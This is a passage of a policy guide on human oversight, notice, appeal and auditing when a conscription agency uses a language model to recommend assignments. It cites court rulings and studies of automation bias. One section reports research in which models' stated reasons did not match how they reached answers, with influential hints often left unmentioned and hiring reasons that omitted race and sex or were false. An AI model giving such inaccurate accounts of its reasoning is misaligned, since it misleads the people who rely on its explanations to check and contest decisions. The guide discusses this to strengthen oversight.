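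Having an officer decide before seeing the model's recommendation achieves little if the officer has read only the model's summary, which may omit a fact that should change the result. The software should show the original documents and withhold any summary until the officer decides. OPM's independent-review condition for American hiring also requires reading the file.

When an officer gives a written reason that cites the file, someone else can check how he read it. A supervisor can't check "suitable for infantry" against the file, but can verify "passed the march test, page 3; back pain mentioned on page 7, no medical finding" in two minutes. The officer has to write the reason himself, because a language model can generate one as easily as it generates a recommendation. The argument for written reasons rests on the finding that accountability reduces automation bias, but it is limited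 because people can also find good reasons for a choice they have already accepted.

For outcomes most people want to avoid, such as assignment to the infantry, the agency can have a second officer review the case. The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm matches from certain high-risk biometric identification systems, but it does not require this for personnel decisions. The second officer should see neither the model's recommendation nor the first officer's choice. Suppose each officer misses 60 percent of the model's errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 36 percent of the errors will get past both. If the same fluent paragraph misleads both officers, the figure will be closer to 60 percent.

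Officers also need the power to overrule the model without being penalized for it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists this power among the conditions for effective oversight, along with knowledge of the case and self-control. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a supervisor's approval, a tired officer will agree. Both choices should require the same written reason, and nobody should count overrulings against an officer in evaluations. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews and workshops put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule. The agency should give this guidance in writing, for example by telling officers to overrule whenever the file doesn't support a fact in the model's reasons.

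Training is the cheapest of the six measures, but it has the weakest evidence behind it and can't give officers the time to read. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status before they chose candidates. Afterwards they were up to 13 points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

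### The staffing sum

With ten reviewers who each work 200 days, the invented agency's sum is:

20,000 files ÷ (10 reviewers × 200 days) = 10 files a day each

7.5 hours ÷ 10 files = 45 minutes a file

If two reviewers handle 20,000 assignments a year, each gets 50 files a day and has nine minutes per file. That is less than the 12-minute benchmark of the Marine Corps promotion boards, and it has to cover both reading the file and writing a reason. The reviewers have time to sign off on the assignments, but not to make a real decision about each one.

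Even the 45 minutes is a best case, since it assumes that files arrive evenly and that reviewers do nothing else. If the agency has to place the whole intake in 50 days, ten reviewers have about 11 minutes a file. A second reading of the 5,000 infantry files at 45 minutes each would take 3,750 hours, or two and a half more reviewers working 1,500 hours a year.

Before buying a system, an agency should estimate how many staff hours real review will take. It can time a few officers on 50 typical files without a model, multiply the average time per file by the total number of files, and compare the result with the staff hours it has. If its budget covers only a fifth of the hours needed, officers will have to sign off on most files without properly reviewing them, whatever the agency's policy on human oversight.

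### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check oversight. An auditor can confirm that reviewers have been trained and that a stop button exists, which is easy but doesn't show that reviewers catch mistakes. Or the agency can run a trial to see whether reviewers notice wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a trial needs a known right answer. Ordinary files don't have one.

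An agency can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in files for which the right answer is known. Two experienced officers first agree on the proper service for each of 100 files. Staff then attach a wrong recommendation to each file, with a paragraph of reasons as convincing as the model's usual ones. One file might recommend infantry for a conscript whose medical record shows a damaged knee. The staff mix these files into the normal work, ten for each reviewer. Reviewers know that the agency plants errors but not where, and a test manager corrects every planted case before any assignment takes effect. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans.

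If the reviewers catch 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations, review has failed. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even at the top of that range they miss half. Individual scores are much less precise. A reviewer who catches four of his ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so the agency should judge the procedure first and individual reviewers only after several rounds.

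To find out why review failed, the agency can give the same 100 files to other officers without any recommendation. If they choose the right service for 90, the recommendations are misleading the reviewers, and having reviewers decide before they see the recommendation should help. If they get only 45 right, the trouble is lack of time, knowledge or clear criteria. Such a low score is quite possible. In an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), caseworkers who advise people on welfare benefits got only 49 percent of answers right without help. The experiment also varied the accuracy of the chatbot that advised them, from 53 to 100 percent, so experiments of this kind are feasible with working staff.

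The agency should split the planted errors evenly between the two language groups. Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 50 in majority files but only 14 of 50 in minority files. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 20 tries, so the review itself would be protecting the majority better than the minority.

Reviewers can also score well by rejecting almost everything, so the agency has to count how often they overrule correct recommendations. Such mistakes can be disastrous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

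### What a low rate of overruling means

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends monitoring how fast officials approve recommendations and how often they reject them, and treats an official who never overrules as evidence that oversight is missing. Fast approval is good evidence of this, because nobody reads a 30-page file in 20 seconds. The rate of overruling is much harder to interpret. If the invented agency's officers overrule 200 of the 20,000 recommendations, or 1 percent, the model may be very good or the officers may be approving its recommendations without checking them.

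Planted errors resolve this. The share of planted errors that officers catch is an estimate of the share of real errors they catch, so:

Real errors ≈ recommendations overruled ÷ share of planted errors caught

| Planted errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | about 210 | about 10 |
| 40 of 100 | 500 | 300 |

The same 200 overrulings could mean about ten conscripts are in the wrong service, or 300. The estimate assumes the officers were right each time they overruled the model, and that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Staff who invent errors tend to make them too obvious, so the agency should plant mistakes the model made in earlier tests.

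The agency should repeat the test at least twice a year and whenever the supplier changes the model, because a good result may not last. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk-scoring tool and then drifted back, according to 2018 research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Reviewers who are alert in the first month may start approving everything instead. At 45 minutes a file, each round takes 75 hours of reviewers' time, or half a percent of the annual total, plus the work of preparing the files.

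### Whether any time is left to save

Proper human review can remove the time savings from using a model. If an officer needs 45 minutes to read a file and decide before he sees the recommendation, the agency needs as many reviewers as it would without the model. The model might still improve decisions, since a disagreement prompts a second look at the file.

One reply is to limit the AI to finding and citing documents. The model would point the officer to the march test on page 3 and the doctor's remark on page 7, and recommend nothing. If that cut the reading time from 45 minutes to 30, the agency would save 5,000 hours a year, the work of more than three reviewers. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this limit in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. At a Canadian child welfare agency, they used a language model to find the case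 notes relevant to each family's written goals. Their tools could help staff follow progress on those goals, but failed to detect the cases that depended on a social worker's professional judgement, which was where staff most wanted help.

Narrow tools can also improve accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers raised their accuracy by 40 percent on average in a randomised trial, although caseworkers tended to use it less over time in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

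A tool that finds documents can still mislead by omission, because an officer who has learned to trust it may not read the pages it never cites. The agency should also test for this by adding one important remark to each of 100 files, then counting how often the tool cites the remark and how often the officer finds it when the tool does not.

Another option is to let the model act alone only when the outcome favours the person. For example, it could grant requests to postpone service until after final school exams, and send an officer every request it would otherwise refuse. Its mistakes would then mostly mean a short delay for the agency, and no conscript would lose out because of a decision the model made alone.

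Reading only the unfavourable recommendations in full works badly for assignments, because the number of places is fixed. Suppose officers read only the 5,000 infantry files in full, which would take two and a half reviewers instead of ten. If they overruled 500 of those recommendations, the agency would have to choose 500 other conscripts for the infantry from 15,000 files that nobody had read. The model could also discriminate in its favourable recommendations. If it was more likely to detect technical talent in majority files, it would fill the signals places mostly from the majority. The officers could then review every remaining file carefully and still send too many minority conscripts to the infantry. An agency should therefore use this shortcut only for benefits that one person can receive without taking them from another.

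## Giving notice, reasons and a way to appeal

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they can see in the file. If a conscript's old knee injury never reached his medical record, officers could read every page and still send him to the infantry. He may be the only person who knows about the knee, so he has to be told about the assignment and the reasons for it, and be able to appeal, before he reports for duty. Although a court can compensate a wrongly rejected clerk a year later, it can't give a conscript back a year spent in the wrong unit or undo an injury he suffered there.

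### What to tell people, and when

The agency should write to each conscript twice. The first letter, sent before a language model reads his file, explains that the model will read it and recommend a kind of service, lists the documents it will read, and gives him two weeks to see the file and correct it. A wrong test score is easiest to fix at this stage because nobody has acted on it yet. The second letter tells him what the model recommended, which assignment the officer chose and why, and how and by when he can object.

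Someone who objects shouldn't have to report to the infantry until another officer has answered him. If the agency sends the second letter 60 days before service starts, and allows 21 days for objections and 14 for the answer, he still has 25 days to prepare. If a mobilisation leaves no time for this, the agency could send him to the basic training that all conscripts share and keep him out of an infantry unit until it has decided his case.

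A notice also has to reach the person it concerns. SUD.UA's *The Military Commissariat Failed to Properly Notify the Reservist* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian legal news site, describes a reservist who had entered his current address in Odesa in the state's Reserve+ app in May 2024. On 18 August 2025 the head of a recruitment office ordered him to appear on 22 August, but the office used his old registered address. On 19 August local officials recorded that he lived in Odesa, not at that address. The same day, the office entered him in Oberig, the national register of people liable for service, as having broken the registration rules, and asked the police to find him and bring him in.

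The Odesa District Administrative Court found no proof that the office had ever notified the reservist. The entry was also premature, since he still had three days to appear. The office argued that the entry was official information, not a penalty, but the court ordered it to remove the entry. The court refused to make the office withdraw its request for the police to search for him, because it would not interfere in dealings between authorities.

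The article does not mention AI, and the mistake was ordinary. An agency can prevent it by sending notices to the most recent address the person has given the state and keeping proof of delivery. Its software should also block the recording of a violation if that proof is missing or the date to appear has not passed.

### Teachers posted by a formula in Italy

Courts have said the most about giving reasons for decisions in cases where a formula assigned or evaluated public employees. In 2016 Italy's education ministry assigned teachers to posts nationwide using an algorithm that was supposed to satisfy their preferences in order of merit. Monterossi's *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* describes a case in which it sent some of the highest-ranked teachers far from their home provinces, to subjects and types of school they had not asked for, while lower-ranked teachers got posts near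 home. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, called these results illogical and irrational and ruled that the teachers should get available posts according to rank and preference.

The second ruling, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), went further. These teachers had also been moved to distant provinces although there were free posts in the ones they preferred, but they had not proved a specific breach of law in each case. The ministry argued that the algorithm simply put its own instructions into mathematical form, and the judges replied that an authority has to prove this. They held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts.

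The court laid down three requirements:

- **People must be able to know and understand the algorithm.** This covers who designed it, how they developed it, which data it uses and what it gives priority to. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it.
- **The algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision.** A person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it, and the decision must remain attributable to the authority that has the legal power to make it.
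- **The algorithm must not discriminate.** The authority should correct input data that would lead to discrimination.

The judges did not accept commercial secrecy as an excuse, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. But they said authorities should generally be encouraged to use automation to allocate posts by objective criteria, and they saw no reason in principle to bar it from decisions that involve discretion.

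The ministry could have explained its algorithm because it followed rules that somebody had written. A language model that reads a file and recommends infantry has no such written rules to explain. French constitutional judges faced a similar problem in 2018, when they reviewed a law that allowed some administrative decisions to be based on an algorithm alone. Monterossi reports that they required the authority to always understand how the system works and how it changes, well enough to explain it in detail to the person concerned. A present-day language model would fail that test, so under that ruling it could not make such decisions alone.

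### Scores nobody could check in Houston

From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly with a statistical model from the software company SAS that compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

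The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) shows how hard it was for anyone to check the teachers' scores. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district admitted that scores could be wrong but would not promptly correct a mistake, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and could change other teachers' scores.

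The judge applied an older rule that a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. He relied on a case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the laboratory's samples retested because they had been destroyed. The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among others. The judge wrote that, given the district's goal of removing low scorers, it "beggars belief" that an officer would feel free to disregard the score. He also accepted that SAS was entitled to its secrets, but wrote that if they made a fair dismissal impossible, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

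This ruling let the claim proceed without deciding it. The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The parties settled that October. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they can't independently test or challenge.

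The teachers' claim rested on their legal interest in keeping their jobs. Job applicants have no such interest, and American courts review draft decisions only within narrow limits. The Houston standard still suits a conscription agency well as a practical test of whether a conscript who has his own file and the reasons could find a mistake. He could spot a march time that belongs to someone else, but he could not check whether 5,000 others were more suitable for infantry than the people the model passed over, because he can't see their files. In Houston, too, each score depended on everyone else's. An outside body with access to all the files has to check that comparison. Drawing lots among everyone who meets a fitness standard would also shrink the problem, since a conscript could check whether he met the standard and watch the draw.

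### The right to an explanation in EU law

A useful European ruling on explanations came from a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how it had reached the result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, the GDPR requires the company in such cases to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of his data it used and how.

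Handing over an algorithm does not satisfy this requirement, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that objects because of trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law can't automatically exclude the right whenever a trade secret is at stake.

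Source code would help most people very little. In *Case 3*, Zußner (2026) discusses a hypothetical Austrian teacher who loses a post to lower-ranked competitors. The court has to examine the facts itself and give its own reasons rather than simply adopt the algorithm's result. It can't force the authority to hand over the code, but it doesn't need the code to see that nobody can justify the outcome.

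The Dun & Bradstreet ruling applies to automated decisions, which can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. The AI Act's right to explanation also covers decisions in which an official had a real part. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, other than those for critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

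It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement to December 2027 covers only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue that the right covers no systems until those rules apply. A civilian employer would be wise to answer requests for an explanation now. A conscript probably can't rely on Article 86 at all because of the defence exclusion, but the conscription agency can still adopt the Court's standard voluntarily.

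### Why a model's own reasons are not enough

The invented agency's model writes a paragraph of reasons for each recommendation, but that paragraph is a poor basis for the letter. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and nothing forces a language model's stated reasons to match the computation behind its recommendation.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found such a mismatch when they traced the internal steps one of its models used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

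Another Anthropic experiment that year tested more directly whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints at the answer to exam-style questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the finding agrees with the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks and by Castleman and colleagues, in which models gave reasons that left out race and sex or were false.

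A model's paragraph can still point the officer to the right page, but it can't serve as the reason for the decision.

An agency can learn more about why a model made a recommendation by experiment than by asking the model. Suppose a conscript wanted signals and the model recommended infantry. Staff change his written-language result from level 2 to level 3, leave the rest of the file alone and run the model 20 times. If it recommends signals in 17 of those runs, compared with one run in 20 on the original file, the language result clearly mattered. This is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested, and it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own output. However, staff test only the changes they think of, and a detail they never varied may have mattered more. Conscripts may also pass on what they learn to friends who want to avoid the infantry, so the agency should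 check facts that are easy to fake.

A conscript can contest reasons that the officer wrote himself. People also misreport their own motives, as the reviewers in the previous section's experiments might well have done. But if an officer writes that a conscript passed the march test and the conscript shows that he failed it, the officer loses his justification and has to decide again. If a model wrote the reasons, disproving one of them doesn't change how the model reached its recommendation.

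### What to keep on record

A conscript can contest a decision properly only if the agency can reconstruct it. It should keep these records for each assignment:

| Record | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|
| The input file exactly as the model received it, with its pages in order | Whether a fact was wrong, a page was missing or a detail should have been removed |
| The model version and its settings, including randomness | Whether this was the version the agency had tested, and what it does if run again |
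| The full prompt | What the agency asked for and which criteria it gave |
| The complete output | What the officer saw |
| The officer's first choice, final decision and own reasons, with page references and times | Whether the officer made a real decision |
| Both letters and proof of delivery | Whether the conscript had time to object |

The prompt given to an AI system deserves as much scrutiny as the person's file. In 2023 the Tallinn Administrative Court ruled on a case about a system that placed pupils in schools. Nyman-Metcalf, writing on Estonia in the same comparative study as Zußner, explains that the system appeared to have favoured what suited the schools, such as an even spread of pupils, over what suited the children. The court held that the body that orders the software is responsible for the instructions it gives, and that the authority must correct a wrong result caused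 by a wrongly set task. An agency that told its model to fill the infantry as quickly as possible would make the same mistake, and nobody could prove it without seeing the prompt.

Storing all this takes little space. A 30-page file holds about 90,000 characters, so the text of 20,000 files takes less than two gigabytes. Rerunning the model is harder, because suppliers retire old versions. An agency that uses an open model can keep its own copy, and one that uses a closed model should have the supplier promise access for as long as conscripts can object. If the model recommends infantry in only 11 of 20 reruns, the reviewing officer should know that it could easily have recommended something else the first time.

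### Claims that the file does not show

If a conscript's records don't mention asthma, a model can't determine whether the conscript is healthy or was never asked. The same problem arises with conscientious objection, the refusal of military service on grounds of belief. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised since 2011 that the right to freedom of conscience can protect objectors. But a conscript's beliefs may not appear in school records or test results, and the conscript may not have mentioned them in the interview. The agency should never have the model guess, because it would have to infer a person's religion or politics from hints. Instead, the agency should use both letters to ask conscripts directly whether they object.

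Software can block such a claim before a person sees it. Pilving describes the case of Mr Tammer, who tried to renew his weapons permit on the Estonian police website. He needed a psychiatrist's certificate but could not get one in time because of long waiting lists, and the site did not accept applications without it. The Supreme Court excused his late application. Under Estonian law, an authority must accept an incomplete application and set a deadline for the missing documents. The majority did not find the site's design unlawful, but a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people complete them.

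The dissent is the better guide for a conscription agency. Tammer risked his permit, but a conscript with an untreated illness could be in an infantry unit before he sees a specialist. The agency should accept a claim in any form, record the date, suspend the assignment and then ask for evidence. The Supreme Court also held, in its case about automated forestry permits, that an authority may automate standard decisions but that a human official must decide complex or unusual ones. Under that rule, an official should decide nearly all claims of conscience or undiagnosed illness, because they are rarely standard.

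Drafts have always attracted false claims, and an easy appeal process will too. A claim should therefore lead to an examination but not change the assignment by itself. If 1,000 of the 5,000 conscripts recommended for infantry reported a health problem and a doctor spent 30 minutes on each, this would take 500 hours, a third of one doctor's working year. The doctor should tell the assigning officer only which duties the conscript can't perform. A separate panel should hear conscientious objectors, who should not have to begin weapons training while they wait.

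### Two letters to one conscript

Emil Sand is an invented conscript from the invented agency's language minority. He asked to serve in signals, and an officer has assigned him to the infantry. The first version of his letter is inadequate:

> Dear Emil Sand,
>
> The Agency has assessed your suitability and assigned you to the infantry. Report to the northern barracks on 5 March at 8:00. The Agency uses modern digital tools and follows all applicable regulations. Failure to report is an offence.

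Emil can't tell from this that a model read his file, what it read, why he didn't get signals or whether he may object. "Modern digital tools" could mean a spreadsheet. An adequate letter, sent on 4 January in both languages, would give him something to work with:

> Dear Emil Sand, Officer K. Lind has assigned you to the infantry from 5 March. You can object until 25 January, and if you do, you will not have to join the infantry until another officer has decided. We gave an AI language model your examination results, school record, interview notes and wishes, with your name, home village and school removed, and it recommended infantry. Officer Lind read the same file and chose infantry before seeing the recommendation. Officer Lind gave these reasons: "You passed the march test (page 3). You asked for signals, which requires level 3 in the written majority language. Your result was level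 2 (page 5)." When we ran the model again, it recommended signals in 17 of 20 runs with your language result changed to level 3, and in one of 20 with your actual result. If you think the result is wrong, you can retake the test before 25 January. Your file mentions no injury or illness. Please tell us now if you have one, even if you have no medical certificate yet, or if your conscience forbids you to bear arms. A doctor or a separate panel will deal with these claims, and we will not give them to the model. You can object by letter, phone or email, in either language and in your own words. Officer M. Dahl, who has had no part in your case, will answer by 8 February. If you disagree with the answer, you can complain to the ombudsman. We enclose your file, our instructions to the model and its full output.

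Software can fill in most of this letter from the records, so the officer has to write only the reasons, which he must give anyway. Objections take more time to handle. If one in ten of the 5,000 infantry conscripts objects and each case takes 90 minutes, the agency needs 750 hours, or half a reviewer's working year. If half of the conscripts object, it needs two and a half reviewers for a year.

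Each successful objection also leaves an infantry place that someone else has to fill. The agency should draw up a reserve list beforehand and tell the people on it. Otherwise officers will be reluctant to grant a good objection in February, because they would have to find a replacement within weeks. A conscript who moves up from the reserve list needs his own letter and the same 21 days to object, even if he starts service later than the rest.

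## Auditing a system in use and suspending it

A successful objection corrects one assignment. If Emil Sand proves that his file contains someone else's language result, an officer changes his post, but neither of them finds out whether the same mix-up has happened to other conscripts. An audit examines many decisions together. The agency has to repeat the audits for as long as it uses the system, because the files differ between intakes and the supplier may change the model.

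### How earlier faults came to light

In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 officers and used an AI tool to find applicants who had already worked in law enforcement. Those applicants needed only four weeks of online training, while everyone else had to take an eight-week course at a federal academy in Georgia. In January 2026, NBC News reported that the tool had put people in the wrong group. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* cites two unnamed officials who said the tool had counted anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé as experienced, including people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

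ICE found the mistake itself, more than a month into the hiring drive, and had staff check résumés by hand. The officials didn't know how many recruits had missed the full course, or whether any had gone out to make arrests. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, denied that anyone had done enforcement work untrained. It said the mistake affected 200 of 12,000 hires and that all 200 then went to the academy, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*. The department also said that two thirds of the applicants were not hired. If it meant the applicants the tool had misjudged, there were about 600 of them.

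In Australia, a fault in a partly automated selection process came to light because losing candidates could appeal. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, advertised a range of mid-level posts in December 2020 and received about 18,000 applications. An outside firm ran the selection with AI-assisted and automated techniques, including psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. The agency promoted 747 public servants. The Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews promotions, then received 279 applications for review and overturned 11 promotions, according to Government News. The commissioner, Linda Waugh, concluded that the process had not always picked the best candidates.

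Eleven out of 279 is about 4 percent, not far above the 3 percent of reviewed promotions that the commissioner's office overturned in 2024–25 (Australian Public Service Commission, *Merit in the APS*). The round stands out more within its own year. The Mandarin's *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process* reports that the office took up 576 promotion decisions in 2021–22 and overturned 12, so this round accounted for at most about half of the reviews but 11 of the 12 reversals. Because the reviews compared candidates, they can't show whether the software, the questionnaires or the people who used them were to blame. They also miss most of the people the software rejected, since outside applicants had no right to this kind of review. Under new Australian guidelines in December 2022, agencies remain accountable for decisions made with AI tools (Riotact, 2022).

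In the third case, no fault was ever proven. On 22 February 2025 OPM began emailing the US government's more than two million civilian employees to ask what each had done that week, in about five bullet points. Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE, had announced that failure to reply would be treated as a resignation. Two days later NBC News, citing three people with knowledge of the plan, reported that a language model would read the answers to help decide whose work was essential. Musk denied it, writing that no language model was needed and that the email was a check on whether the worker had a pulse. OPM told agencies the same day that replying was voluntary, and it dropped the weekly reports that August. By then more than a million people had answered, and none of them could find out whether a model had read their reply.

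### Who is independent enough

In the ICE case the agency checked itself, and its mistake became public only because officials talked to reporters. The Australian commissioner was in a better position because she worked outside the agency, but she still relied on it for resources. Her promotion review team had only two people, and a surge in applications created a backlog. *Spike in promotion review requests forces Services Australia to cough up cash* (Coade, 2022) reports that Services Australia then agreed to fund two more posts in her office. The money was probably necessary, and nothing suggests that it softened the reviews. But an auditor who depends on the audited agency for staff can expect less help after an unwelcome finding.

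American policy sets a lower standard, since the independent reviewer that M-25-21 requires works in the same agency. Agencies found even independent evaluation hard to arrange under the Biden-era rules, and it was among the requirements they most often asked for more time to meet, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Qualified people are also scarce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the federal government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Contractors helped build 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed who built them, and a contractor has an interest in a favorable evaluation.

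The invented agency could split the work. Its own staff would watch the figures for each intake, since they are closest to the data. An outside body, such as a parliamentary ombudsman with security-cleared staff, would audit the system once a year and whenever else it chose. Parliament would pay for the audits directly, including the cost of a statistician who has never worked for the agency or the supplier.

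The outside body should not have to wait for a complaint. Australia's Public Service Regulations 2023 (Australian Government, 2025) let the commissioner review a selection process on her own initiative as well as at an employee's request. This matters for conscripts, who can't see when a model treats their whole village badly.

### What the auditors need to see

An auditor must be able to demand evidence. *Recruitment rewired*, a review of automated hiring by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, relies on evidence from more than 30 employers who agreed to talk. That is a sensible way to learn how such tools work, but the employers with the most to hide had good reason to decline.

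Auditors should first find out which AI systems the agency's staff use, since an officer can paste a file into a general chatbot without telling anyone. OPM's *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes a useful check, in which security staff receive an alert when someone deploys a new AI system and a dashboard flags any system missing from the agency's inventory.

They then need the stored files, prompts and outputs, the separate record of each conscript's language group, and permission to run the model themselves. They must also draw the sample themselves, because an agency that chooses its own files can pick the ones in good order. The supplier's documents will not replace any of this. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scored the public documentation of 39 models on 21 questions. The totals ran from 18 to 38 out of 42, and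 suppliers described their training-data safeguards and their work against bias especially poorly.

The auditors can publish most of their results without revealing military secrets. An annual report could include the number of files sampled, the number of errors found, the infantry rate in each language group, the number of successful objections, the date of every model change, and each suspension with its reason. For small groups, the auditors should publish a range so that nobody can identify a conscript. They can also publish individual findings. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Find out if a promotion decision and selection exercise has been reviewed* lists the agency and vacancy for each review, including one at the Department of Home Affairs that the Commissioner's office started itself.

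### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors draw 300 of the invented agency's 20,000 assignments at random. Two experienced officers from outside the agency read each file without seeing the model's recommendation or the final assignment. Because good officers can disagree about suitability, they count an assignment as an error only if the file clearly contradicts it, for example because the conscript fails a stated requirement for the post. They find no errors.

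This does not mean that there are none. The auditors can ask how high the true error rate could be and still produce a clean sample one time in 20:

(1 − error rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the error rate = 0.0099, or about 1%

One percent of 20,000 is 200 conscripts. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the size of the sample, so to bring it down to 0.1 percent, or 20 conscripts, the auditors would need about 3,000 clean files. At 45 minutes a file, one reading of 300 files takes 225 hours, and one reading of 3,000 takes 2,250 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. The second reader doubles both figures.

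A random sample of 300 would also contain only about 60 minority files. Even if none of the 60 contained errors, the error rate for the minority could still be nearly 5 percent, or about 195 of the 4,000 minority conscripts. The auditors should therefore draw 300 files from each group.

If a sample does contain errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Six errors in 300 suggest a rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could be between about 0.7 and 4.3 percent, or 150 to 860 conscripts. That is too imprecise for ranking agencies, but it is enough to justify looking for a cause.

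Small samples are good at catching serious faults. By the department's own figures, ICE's tool misplaced 1.7 percent of the people hired. A random check of 300 hires would have found about five of them, with less than a 1 percent chance of finding none. Two people could have done the check in a few days, because they only had to see whether each résumé showed police experience.

An audit's timing matters as much as its size, because a conscript who has already begun infantry training cannot get that time back. Suppose the invented agency takes in 5,000 conscripts four times a year. The auditors should sample 300 files from each intake after the officers decide but before the letters go out. If they find no errors in any of the four samples, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 0.25 percent, or 50 of the year's 20,000 conscripts.

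The agency also has to compare the groups' infantry rates at each intake, because reading files will not reveal a gap between them. With 4,000 majority and 1,000 minority conscripts, the rates typically differ by 1.5 points by chance. If the agency has removed its unjustified criteria and expects equal rates, a gap of more than 5 points would arise by chance about once in 900 intakes. If the 10-point gap from the agency's earlier test persisted, the measured gap would exceed 5 points at almost every intake. An underlying gap of 3 points usually would not produce so large a difference at a single intake, but it would stand out in the year's total, where chance accounts for less than 1 point.

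### When the supplier changes the model

An audit applies only to the model the auditors examined. Suppliers replace models often, and the same file can get a different score from the new version. The US rules call for a reassessment after a "significant modification", which M-25-21 defines as a change that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency can't tell whether a change fits that description until it has tested the new version, so it should run at least a short test after every change, including its own changes to the prompt or interview form.

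The invented agency could keep 1,000 old files for this purpose, 800 from the majority and 200 from the minority. It first runs the old version on them twice, and 12 recommendations change through randomness alone. It then runs the new version, and 45 recommendations differ from the first run. The update has therefore probably altered about 33 recommendations in every 1,000, or 660 across a year's conscripts. Officers can read the 45 files in under a week to judge whether the new recommendations are better.

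They should also check whose recommendations changed. If 20 of the 45 changed recommendations belong to minority conscripts, the update changed 10 percent of minority files and 3 percent of majority files, and the agency has to repeat its discrimination tests before it goes further. Whatever this check shows, the full validity tests and the planted errors should follow before a new version handles a whole intake.

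An agency cannot audit a system in use if the supplier replaces the model without notice. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of a change, for example 60 days, and to keep the old version running until the agency has finished its audit. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers decides for itself when to change models.

### Setting the stopping conditions in advance

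An official who has to decide during an intake whether a fault is serious enough to stop the system will be under pressure to carry on. The agency has paid for it, the barracks expect their recruits, and each error looks like an exception. It is easier to be strict beforehand. The invented agency could publish these conditions before it starts:

| What triggers a suspension | What has to happen before a restart |
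|---|---|
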